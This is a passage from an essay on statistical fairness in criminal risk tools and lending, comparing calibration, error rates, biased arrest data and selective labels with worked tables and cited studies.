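Long defends the first premise with an example about grading. One class section has written 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and another has written 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher's B grades are right 80 percent of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. So 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A in the first section get a B, compared with 40 percent in the second. A student in the second section who wrongly got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that a B would have had the same 20 percent chance of being wrong in either section, so the student has no reason to wish he had been in the other one.

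Whether this answer works depends on what the student knows when he compares the sections. The 20 percent applies to someone who already has a B. Before grading, a student who knows only that he writes A papers faces a 40 percent chance of a B in his own section and a 10 percent chance in the other. Patty and Penn (2023) give a formal basis for this kind of comparison in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which roughly means that nobody would prefer the other group's treatment. They also tie predictive parity to another condition about individual welfare, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to people's interests.

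Long could reply that the same teacher would give the student's paper the same grade in either section. That is right, but the false positive rates differ because A papers in the second section look more like B papers to her. If the A papers in both sections had looked alike to her, the same marking would have produced the same rate.

For defendants, the reason for such a resemblance matters. If police stop Greens more often, a Green who will never reoffend may have as many arrests on file as a Blue who will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes this problem, which the philosopher David Gray Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. People from disadvantaged groups find it harder to show that they are good risks. They have a real complaint about the evidence, but changing the threshold would not improve that evidence.

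Long also argues that, because the scores are calibrated, the county would need different thresholds for the two groups to equalize their false positive rates. If it detained Blues with scores of 3 or higher, their false positive rate would rise to 35 percent, close to the Greens' 37 percent. But it would then jail another 200 Blues, 160 of whom would not have offended, while releasing Greens who scored 3. By the threshold formula, the county would be treating a wrongful release as 4 to 9 times as bad as a needless detention for Blues, and 1.5 to 4 times as bad for Greens.

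Long accepts different thresholds when errors harm one group more, and thinks pretrial detention may well harm Black defendants more than white ones. But that reason has nothing to do with base rates. If the county used the same scores to award cash grants, equal false positive rates would require it to make grants harder to get for the group with the higher base rate. A defender of equal error rates can require them only where a high score brings a burden. This reply works for the cash example but not for the grading one, where a B is a burden and nobody thinks the teacher should raise one section's grades.

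### Same threshold, different error rates

Error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate. In the table below, the county detains everyone with a risk of 40 percent or more, and each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 would be rearrested.

| Spread of risk in the group | Detained | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blues' spread, from 5% to 60% | 240 | 15% | 40% |
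| 800 people at 10% and 200 at 60% | 200 | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone at 20% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) brought the problem of infra-marginality into the debate about algorithms. They argue that a decision-maker treats two groups alike if the least risky person it detains, the one at the margin, is equally risky in each group. An error rate also counts everybody far from the margin, and how many there are depends on how risk is distributed in the group, which the decision-maker did not choose.

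An auditor therefore cannot tell from two groups' error rates whether they face the same threshold. The county could almost equalise its error rates by jailing Blues at a lower risk than Greens. A better test for a double standard compares the groups' rearrest rates among people just above the threshold. In this county, both rates are 40 percent. With real records, this test needs a good estimate of each person's risk, and people disagree about which facts should go into that estimate.

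### The case for calibration

Long does think that fairness requires calibration once the county has set appropriate thresholds. A single threshold is stricter for a group whose risk the scores overstate, as with PATTERN's old cut-off for women. In Long's example, a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants, so judges who detain everyone with an 8 expose Black defendants with that score to twice the risk of needless detention. This weakens Hellman's separation of belief from action, because a judge's mistaken belief about a group's risk leads the judge to treat its members more harshly. Hellman allows that inaccuracy can be unfair, but says it matters which way the scores err. PATTERN errs in the harmful direction for Black women, because it overpredicts their risk.

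Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a case in which a predictor is obviously fair and then checks which measures it violates. Each person in a population randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor reports the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A happens to have 12 people with coins at 0.75 and 8 with coins at 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins at 0.6 and 10 with coins at 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land in exactly these proportions, so each room has 10 heads and 10 tails.

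| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
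| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every row differs between the rooms, though the base rates are equal. But the predictor never considers the room, uses the one relevant fact, and makes the best possible predictions. It satisfies only one of the eleven measures Hedden examines, calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that the predictor is fair, so none of the ten measures it violates is necessary for fairness. He doesn't say that calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that violating the other measures can be evidence of unfairness.

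Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example proves less than it seems to. One can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but one can't release a defendant many times to learn his risk, so COMPAS estimates it from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think that judging a person by the conduct of others in this way needs a special justification. A driver might accept a higher insurance premium because of her own accidents but object to one based on the accidents of other people her age. If predictions from other people's data are acceptable only when their errors fall proportionately on different groups, equal error rates might be necessary for COMPAS to be fair, even though they are unnecessary for coins.

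This reply shows that such a condition is possible, but Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which measure it would be. Hedden also has a second version of the case, which doesn't involve coins. It can use any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending from people's records, with the people assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, and again the tool treats nobody unfairly because of their room. This version does use other people's data.

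Another reply is that the people in room B have no history of disadvantage, such as being kept out of good schools or policed more heavily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone object to models that predict less well for a disadvantaged group than for others, if the developer could fix this without making the other predictions unreasonably worse. The coin predictor passes this test because no one could make it more accurate for room B, but a bail tool might fail it. Hedden's argument is sound against the claim that equal error rates are necessary everywhere, but it does not rule out conditions like this one, which depend on a group's situation and on what the developer could have done.

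Benjamin Eva and Fabian Beigang each try to keep a statistical test. Eva requires each group's average score to match its base rate. The coin predictor satisfies this too, with an average of 0.5 in both rooms. Eva's underlying idea is that it is unfair to treat unequally risky groups as equally risky. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample: airports screen everyone's bags, and many people think that is fair because it ignores differences in risk. Beigang would compare pairs of people who are alike except for race, so that differences in base rates don't affect the comparison. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny that one can separate a social category so neatly from the traits that go with it. If heavy policing is part of what it is to be Black in America, a pair with matching arrest records may not be alike in the way the test requires.

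### What calibration can hide

Calibration by race reveals little about one person's risk, because everyone belongs to many groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) gives the example of a tool that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people, 80 percent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 percent of women, and 70 percent of white women aged 20. Philosophers call the question of which rate is Emily's risk the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group that consists of its mistakes.

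Hu's argument undermines the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. A defender of calibration could instead claim only that it protects groups from a particular kind of error. An auditor can still test that claim, but has to name the groups and explain the choice. Checking race and sex together would reveal a problem for Black women that separate checks could miss. The audit can also report the size of a disparity instead of a pass or fail. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the gap in outcomes between two groups at each score, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to scores where both groups are well represented.

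A lender can deliberately discriminate and still get a perfect result. Suppose it has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. In each group, payment records would show that 400 people have a 2 percent chance of default, 200 have a 6 percent chance and 400 have a 10 percent chance. The lender wants to avoid Black borrowers, so it uses payment records only for white applicants and assigns every Black applicant the group's average risk of 6 percent. It approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 5 percent.

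| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | 2%, 6% and 10% | 6% for everyone |
| Default rate at a score of 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Approved | 400 | 0 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 548 of 940 | 940 of 940 |

Every score matches the observed default rate in both groups, so the lender passes a calibration test, and the average gap from *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* would be zero. But the lender has refused 400 Black applicants who were as safe as the white applicants it approved. It could get a similar result without recording race if it ignored payment records in postcodes where most applicants are Black. Long credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with a version of this point about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. In a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that calibration "provides little guarantee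 that decisions are equitable".

The error rates do reveal a difference here, which supports Hellman's use of them as a warning. To find the cause, the auditor should ask which data the lender had but left out, and test whether including that data would have improved its predictions for Black applicants. A similar check would catch a bail tool that gave every Green a risk of 30 percent and every Blue a risk of 20 percent. Those scores would be calibrated by group and satisfy Eva's test, but they would be based on ethnicity alone.

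### Objections that no measure can answer

Some critics reject the search for the right measure. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Green has since argued for "substantive fairness", which considers the social conditions behind the base rates and what a decision does to people. One objection is that a bail judge can't change those conditions, such as the quality of a city's schools, before ruling on a case. But the county does control what happens to people with high scores. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson argues that officials should respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever possible. If a score of 4 led to a free ride to court instead of jail, the Greens' higher false positive rate would mean that more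 of them were given unnecessary rides, not that more were jailed unnecessarily.

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) makes the related criticism that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change welfare between and within groups. If each detention lasts 30 days, Greens who would not have offended spend a total of 7,800 days in jail, and Blues who would not have offended spend 3,600.

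A full account of welfare would also include the people who would otherwise be victims of the crimes that detention prevents. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would count these benefits, because many victims belong to the same group as the offender. Hellman objects that a benefit to other Greens can't make up for unfairness to the Greens the county scored. In her example, an exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades, so less skilled men who never took it face weaker competition for jobs. Their gain does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example is persuasive about fairness between the people scored, but a county deciding whether to use a bail tool at all still has reason to count everyone the tool affects.

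Viganò and colleagues compare several versions of the claim that officials should judge people as individuals. For Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, it means using all relevant information that is reasonably available. The PSA does badly on this version because its scoring staff must ignore everything a defendant tells them, although the judge may still consider what the defendant said. For Benjamin Eidelson, it means recognising that people partly shape their lives by their own choices. An auditor could check whether a tool gives weight to choices, such as attending every hearing for five years, or mostly to facts like age.

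Frederick Schauer doubts that anyone can avoid generalising. For example, a missed hearing counts against a defendant because people who have missed one hearing often miss another. Viganò and colleagues answer that one can generalise from a single person's past, as when a driver's premium depends only on her own record. A bail tool could hardly do this, since most defendants have had too few hearings to show a pattern. Viganò and colleagues accept that strong reasons can override the principle, and that it gives way when individual information is scarce or expensive. The principle therefore allows the county to use a forecast if it can justify doing so.

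A stricter objection is that people should be punished only for what they have done, and only as much as they deserve. On this view, adding a year to a sentence because of a forecast punishes someone for a crime he has not committed, which would be just as wrong if the forecast were perfectly accurate. Defenders of bail tools can answer that pretrial detention is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, but this defence does not apply to sentencing. Long also suspects that even pretrial detention may violate the rights of someone who really would have been rearrested. One compromise is to base the maximum sentence on desert and let a low risk score reduce it, but never let a high score raise it. An auditor could test this by checking that no sentence exceeds what the offence alone would justify.

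Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, criticise the step from prediction to decision. A county that knows someone has a 40 percent risk of missing court still does not know whether a text message, a lift or a week in jail would change that risk. They argue that adopting a tool is a change of policy, so evaluators should ask whether it improves people's lives. In earlier work, four of their co-authors, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, had gone further, arguing that "predictive optimization", making decisions about individuals by predicting their futures, is not legitimate where the stakes are high.

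Accuracy and equal error rates alone would not meet that objection, since a tool could have both and still lead to useless detentions. But a county that drops its tool still has to decide whom to release, so Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the tool with what would happen without it. At a bail hearing, that means the judge's discretion, and judges also make forecasts, even if they never write them down. The tool compares less well if the county has a third option, such as releasing nearly everyone with reminders of their court dates.

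### What an auditor can do when values conflict

An auditor checking the county's tool can't settle these disputes but still has to write a report. One option is to apply the county's own criterion. The tool passes if the county promised that a score would mean the same risk for Greens and Blues, but fails badly if it promised that innocent people in both groups would be equally likely to go free. If the county promised only fairness, it has to choose between these criteria first, and the certificate should state the chosen criterion instead of calling the tool "fair".

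A second option is to report several measures for each policy that the county could adopt.

| Who goes to jail | False positive rate, Greens and Blues | Needless detentions | Released and rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from score 4 | 37% and 15% | 380 | 140 |
| Everyone with score 5 | 11% and 6% | 128 | 308 |
| Greens with score 5, Blues from score 4 | 11% and 15% | 200 | 260 |
| Greens from score 4, Blues from score 3 | 37% and 35% | 540 | 100 |

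Raising the threshold for everyone cuts the gap in false positive rates from 22 points to about 5 without treating any Green differently from a Blue with the same score. It spares 252 people a needless detention and leads to 168 more rearrests. Someone who saw only the two groups' error rates under the current policy would not know this option existed. But officials cannot tell from the table alone which row to choose, and they could quote whichever column suits them.

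The auditor could also ask the people affected, including defendants, victims and their families. In a qualitative study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which Viganò and colleagues cite, some participants accepted predictions based on a person's own past behaviour but objected to predictions based on other people's data. None of the four policies would satisfy them, because the tool bases all its scores on other people's data. A survey of residents should therefore let them reject forecasts altogether instead of picking a row.

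A public vote has a similar limitation. California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Liu and colleagues note that advocacy groups had warned of inaccurate and biased tools, but the result does not show how many voters shared that concern. A majority's preference also does not make a policy fair. If Blues outnumber Greens, they might vote for the policy that jails more Greens. The auditor should report each group's answers separately and leave the decision to officials who answer to both.

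Finally, the auditor can decline to certify the tool. The auditor should do so if the county promises both calibrated scores and exactly equal error rates, which no version of this tool could provide, if the county refuses to say what it means by fairness, or if its promise rules out forecasts. Mayson argues that a risk can't justify coercion if officials can't measure it without racial distortion. An auditor who accepts that principle would withhold certification until the county had shown that its arrest data were sound enough. The county may use the tool anyway, so the auditor should still publish the counts for each group, which a defendant's lawyer could use to challenge a detention.

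## Whether the data record what the value is about

The tables for the Greens and the Blues depend on the assumptions that rearrest was the event the county cared about and that every defendant's outcome was known, even for people who stayed in jail. Either assumption can be false for real records. Lenders' records also often omit applicants' race, so an auditor may not know which group each applicant belongs to.

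### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

A county that detains people to prevent crime has a record of arrests but no full record of crime. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a person's chance of arrest is the chance that he offends multiplied by the chance that police arrest him if he does. A tool trained on arrests predicts that product, so it can't distinguish a group that offends more from a group that police watch more closely.

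Suppose police arrest 90 percent of the Greens who offend and 60 percent of the Blues who do. The share of each group who offend at a given score is then the group's arrest rate at that score divided by 0.9 for Greens or 0.6 for Blues.

| Score | Rearrested, both groups | Greens who offend | Blues who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 44% | 67% |
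| 5 | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Whole group | 30% of Greens, 20% of Blues | 33% | 33% |

The scores are still perfectly calibrated for arrests. But a third of each group offends, so policing alone produced the gap between their arrest rates of 30 and 20 percent. A Blue with a score of 4 is 1.5 times as likely to offend as a Green with the same score. The county's policy of detaining everyone who scores 4 or higher also looks different when the auditor counts offences instead of arrests.

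| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value, counting arrests | 48% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value, counting offences | 53% | 83% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 37% | 15% |
| False positive rate, counting offences | 35% | 6% |

An auditor with only court records would see the rows for arrests but could not calculate the other rows, because the 90 and 60 percent figures are not in the records.

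Adding more facts to the model can make the problem worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Its residents are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes the neighbourhood predicts arrests better and will score higher in a validation study based on arrests. But it wrongly rates the residents as more likely to commit crimes. In the paper's simulations, a simpler model sometimes predicted behaviour better even though it predicted arrests worse.

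Arrests are also used to calculate risk scores. Grunwald (2024), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Records*, compared official arrest records with what people in a long-running study of young offenders said they had done. Black subjects had committed 53 percent fewer property offences, 30 percent fewer violent offences and 23 percent fewer drug offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests. The result depends on honest answers, and Grunwald found little sign that Black and white subjects differed in honesty, except possibly about drug trafficking. A tool that counts arrests therefore treats a Black person and a white person with the same number of arrests as having the same past, although the Black person has probably committed fewer offences. Its predictions can still be accurate if police keep arresting people in the same way.

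How much biased arrest records distort risk scores is largely unknown. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They described several ways biased records could bias a tool, but found that few researchers had tried to measure the effect. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed one method for doing so, which estimates the offences missing from police records and uses those estimates to test both the tool and its evaluation.

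### Are violent arrests a better measure?

Some researchers answer that auditors should use arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for carrying drugs. The racial make-up of the violent offenders victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested for violence, and several studies found that police arrest Black violent offenders less often than white ones.

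*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
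| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

If these rates applied everywhere, a score based on violent arrests would understate Black people's offending. A 20 percent chance of arrest would correspond to a 36 percent chance of offending for a white person (20 / 0.56) and 48 percent for a Black person. But the gap comes mostly from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89 percent of offenders were Black, and in 54 percent in Nashville, where 57 percent were Black. Within each city, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders. An auditor who corrected a Memphis tool with the 16-state figures would therefore introduce an error.

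Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They could not isolate the effect of race in their regressions, because its apparent direction changed depending on which kinds of incident they included. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who studied Black and white people who had committed an offence together and found that the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The data also leave out unreported crimes.

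Arrests for violent crimes are a different proxy with their own errors. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the recorded rapes, so a tool could severely understate the risk from sex offenders. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that violent rearrests are rare, so developers have few cases to train a model on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, whose data depend less on how many officers a city employs. But missed dates are a poor measure of danger, and they don't distinguish people who fled from people who forgot.

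An auditor can still calculate how unequal policing would have to be to change a conclusion. The Greens and Blues offend at equal rates if police are 30 / 20 = 1.5 times as likely to arrest a Green who offends as a Blue who offends. If local evidence puts that ratio between 1 and 1.5, the Greens' offending rate is also between 1 and 1.5 times the Blues'.

Sometimes an auditor needs to know only the direction of the bias in arrest data, not its size. PATTERN's general tool overpredicted Black men's recidivism by 6.6 percentage points relative to white men with the same score. If police are at least as likely to arrest Black men as white men for the same conduct, the tool's relative overprediction of actual offending is at least that large. The auditor has to defend this assumption, especially for the violent tool, given the finding that police are less likely to arrest Black offenders than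 white offenders for assault and robbery.

### Does a score predict something it should not?

A score can also fail by tracking the wrong characteristic. Psychologists call the related requirement discriminant validity: a scale meant to measure depression, for example, should not measure anxiety instead. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of this requirement for risk scores. An auditor can run the test with the scores and outcomes, without the model's weights.

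The auditor first names an acceptable outcome, such as rearrest within two years, and something the score should not be predicting, such as whether the defendant is under 25. The test then has four steps:

1. Using cases set aside for the purpose, convert each score into a probability of rearrest and, separately, into a probability of being under 25.
2. For every other defendant, measure how far each probability was from the truth.
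3. Subtract the error for rearrest from the error for age.
4. Test whether the differences are positive by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a 22-year-old's score corresponds to a 60 percent chance of rearrest and a 30 percent chance of being under 25, and police don't rearrest him. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36 for rearrest and 0.7² = 0.49 for age, so the score predicted whether he would be rearrested better than whether he was under 25.

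A tool passes if the auditor can reject the hypothesis that it predicts the forbidden characteristic at least as well as the permitted outcome. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small. If there are several permitted outcomes, the auditor ranks the tool's prediction errors for each person from smallest to largest and checks whether the error for the forbidden characteristic tends to come last.

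Coston applied the test to COMPAS scores from Broward County, and COMPAS passed for neither age nor race. For age, the p-value was close to 1, so there was no sign that the score predicted rearrest better. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 set for two tests. If race had been the only test, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

The result for age is weaker evidence than it looks. About one in five defendants in ProPublica's file was under 25, so a score that contained no information about age would convert to a 20 percent chance for everyone, with an average squared error of only 0.16. About 45 percent of defendants were rearrested, and giving everyone that figure produces an error of about 0.25. COMPAS would have to cut this error by more than a third to do better on rearrest than an uninformative score does on age, and a tool with an AUC of 0.70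 can't reduce it by nearly that much. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep different base rates from driving the comparison, but rare characteristics still get lower errors after the conversion. The result for race is less affected because about half the defendants were Black.

The AUC doesn't have this problem. Coston reports an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so COMPAS scores predicted whether someone was under 25 almost as well as they predicted rearrest. Some overlap is unavoidable if young people are rearrested more often. An auditor could test whether the score adds anything beyond age by checking how well it predicts rearrest among defendants of the same age. Even if the score clearly passed, the problem with arrests would remain, because the test treats rearrest as an acceptable outcome to predict.

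### Outcomes that nobody saw

Coston's sample also excluded defendants who stayed in jail, because they had no chance to reoffend. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Here, judges decided whom to release, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

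Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants with the same score, and police rearrest 140 of them, or 20 percent. The data don't show how many of the 300 in jail would have been rearrested if released. The simplest solution is to assume that they would have behaved like those released, as Stevenson and Doleac did for a sentencing tool in Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But judges also act on facts that the tool never records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so the defendants in jail may be riskier than their scores suggest.

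Without any assumption about the 300 people in jail, the rearrest rate for all 1,000 could be from 14 percent, if none of the 300 would have been rearrested, to 44 percent, if all of them would have been. An auditor who can defend the view that the people in jail would have been at least as likely to be rearrested as those released, but no more than twice as likely, can narrow the range to between 20 and 26 percent.

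Missing outcomes can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose that of every 1,000 Greens with a certain score, 600 have a 10 percent risk of rearrest and 400 have a 40 percent risk, and the same is true of Blues. Judges can tell the lower-risk people from the higher-risk ones, but the tool can't. The judges release all the lower-risk people, plus 300 of the higher-risk Blues but only 100 of the higher-risk Greens. Among those released, 14 percent of Greens and 20 percent of Blues are rearrested, so the score seems to overstate the Greens' risk. The true rate is 22 percent in both groups, and the gap appears only because judges were harsher on Greens. The problem is smaller for PATTERN, since most federal prisoners are eventually released.

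### Learning from judges who disagree

Lakkaraju and co-authors proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The auditor starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, many of whom other judges would have jailed. The auditor then treats those the tool rates riskiest as if they had been jailed, adding more until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge.

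| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge plus tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Released and missed court | 180 | 140 | 125 |

The tool removes 100 people from the lenient judge's releases, 55 of whom had missed court. Of the people still released, 125 missed court, which is 15 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, so the auditor does not have to guess what people in jail would have done if released.

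The method works only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier defendants. The method also can't evaluate a policy that releases more than 90 percent of defendants, because no judge released that many. The tool can't release any of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed, so the comparison is between the strict judge and a combination of the lenient judge and the tool. The comparison also depends on one judge's cases, and with 1,000 defendants per judge, chance could easily produce a difference of 15. The auditor would need about 4,000 defendants per judge before a gap of this proportion became statistically significant.

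Lakkaraju also worked with a team led by Jon Kleinberg on a study of bail in New York City, published in 2018. The team trained a machine learning model on past cases and simulated the results of releasing people according to its predictions. Judges differed in leniency and received cases at random, so the team could use outcomes from lenient judges to estimate how people jailed by stricter ones would have behaved. No such outcomes existed for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the team repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much riskier those defendants were than their records indicated.

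Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut either what the study calls crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. "Crime" here meant mainly missed court dates, so the first figure does not show that robberies would fall. If a city jails 1,000 people and has 1,000 failures among those it releases, it could either reduce the failures to 753 without jailing more people or jail 581 people without more failures. The simulated policy could also reduce racial disparities in jailing.

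Judges had the most difficulty with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48 percent. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest remaining defendants.

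Comparing judges with a model also requires an assumption about what the judges were trying to do. If a judge releases a high-risk defendant who cares for a sick child, the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that the child mattered more. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It is less serious for bail, where judges had a legal duty to consider risk, than for sentencing, where they also consider what the offender deserves. The Kleinberg team still found gains from using its model when it allowed for judges who might care about a defendant's job or family.

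Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with the model's where they made these mistakes improved the results. Whether the city should have replaced all the decisions depended on how it weighed jailing against misconduct. An auditor could therefore support a claim that a model would improve some decisions in New York, but the study gives no figure for COMPAS or the PSA, which use different formulas.

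The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used the decisions of New York's judges to measure discrimination by an algorithm. To compare error rates by race, they needed to know how many defendants of each race would commit misconduct if everyone were released. No judge releases everyone, but an auditor can estimate those numbers by comparing outcomes across judges.

Suppose judges release 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, and 18, 20, 22 and 24 percent of the people they release, respectively, commit misconduct. Extending this straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 26 percent. If the last people released are much riskier than the others, the line bends upward and the rate might be 30 percent. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race, and for the people the algorithm would release. The method requires cases to be assigned to judges almost at random,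 and judges to affect misconduct only through the decision to release. A judge who also sends more people to drug treatment would violate the second condition.

When Arnold, Dobbie and Hull set their algorithm to release 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual average, it released white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This disparity accounted for 77 percent of the overall racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. It came mainly from defendants who would have committed misconduct, among whom the algorithm released white people at a higher rate. They found a similar disparity with a simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool.

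Their measure compares people by what they would have done, so it is close to a comparison of error rates, and Long's objections to such comparisons would apply to it too. It also doesn't correct for unequal policing, because it counts rearrest as misconduct.

### Refused applicants and thin credit files

Lenders don't see whether the people they refuse would have repaid. The woman with a score of 640 was refused because 8 of every 100 past borrowers with similar scores had fallen behind. But the lender's threshold was 680, so it had approved those borrowers as exceptions. Perhaps an employee approved them because they had steady jobs, in which case 8 percent understates the risk of other applicants at 640. Or perhaps they paid higher interest, which made default more likely, and 8 percent overstates the risk of a loan on standard terms.

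Lenders don't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and they call attempts to estimate this "reject inference". The simplest version gives refused applicants the default rate of accepted applicants with similar files. It fails if the lender knew something about the accepted applicants that isn't in the data. A lender can also check credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. This leaves out people whom every lender refused, and the other loan may have been smaller or had different terms.

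The best evidence comes from approving a random sample of applicants below the threshold. Suppose the lender does this for 200 people with scores near 640, and 14 default. The default rate is 7 percent, but with so few loans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. The lender's limit was 5 percent, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the lender's own standard justified refusing these applicants. A larger trial would narrow the range but lead to more defaults.

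Even when a lender has data on outcomes, it may know too little about some applicants to predict whether they will default, because their credit files are thin, with few accounts or a short history. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups have a 2 percent risk of default and half have a 10 percent risk, and the lender accepts anyone with an estimated risk below 5 percent. Among applicants with clean files, 90 percent have the 2 percent risk in the first group, but only 60 percent do in the second, where files are thin.

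| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe borrowers among those with clean files | 90% | 60% |
| Average risk of people with clean files | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The lender refuses everyone in the second group, even though the estimates are calibrated and the groups are equally risky. The result resembles what happened when the lender deliberately ignored Black applicants' payment records, except that here the records don't exist.

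Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found this pattern in American credit data. Widely used scores predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contained less useful information. The design of the scoring models, including the absence of race as an input, mattered much less. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gaps in approval rates. That estimate depends on their assumptions about how lenders would respond, but an auditor can check the scores' precision directly by comparing the AUC for thick and thin files in each group. If the files explain the gap in precision, changing the model's weights will help little, and the lender needs other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments.

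### Estimating race from a name and an address

For most loans other than mortgages, US rules bar lenders from asking applicants their race. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates by race has to estimate each applicant's race, usually from surname and address. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of each small area, and auditors combine the two using Bayes' rule.

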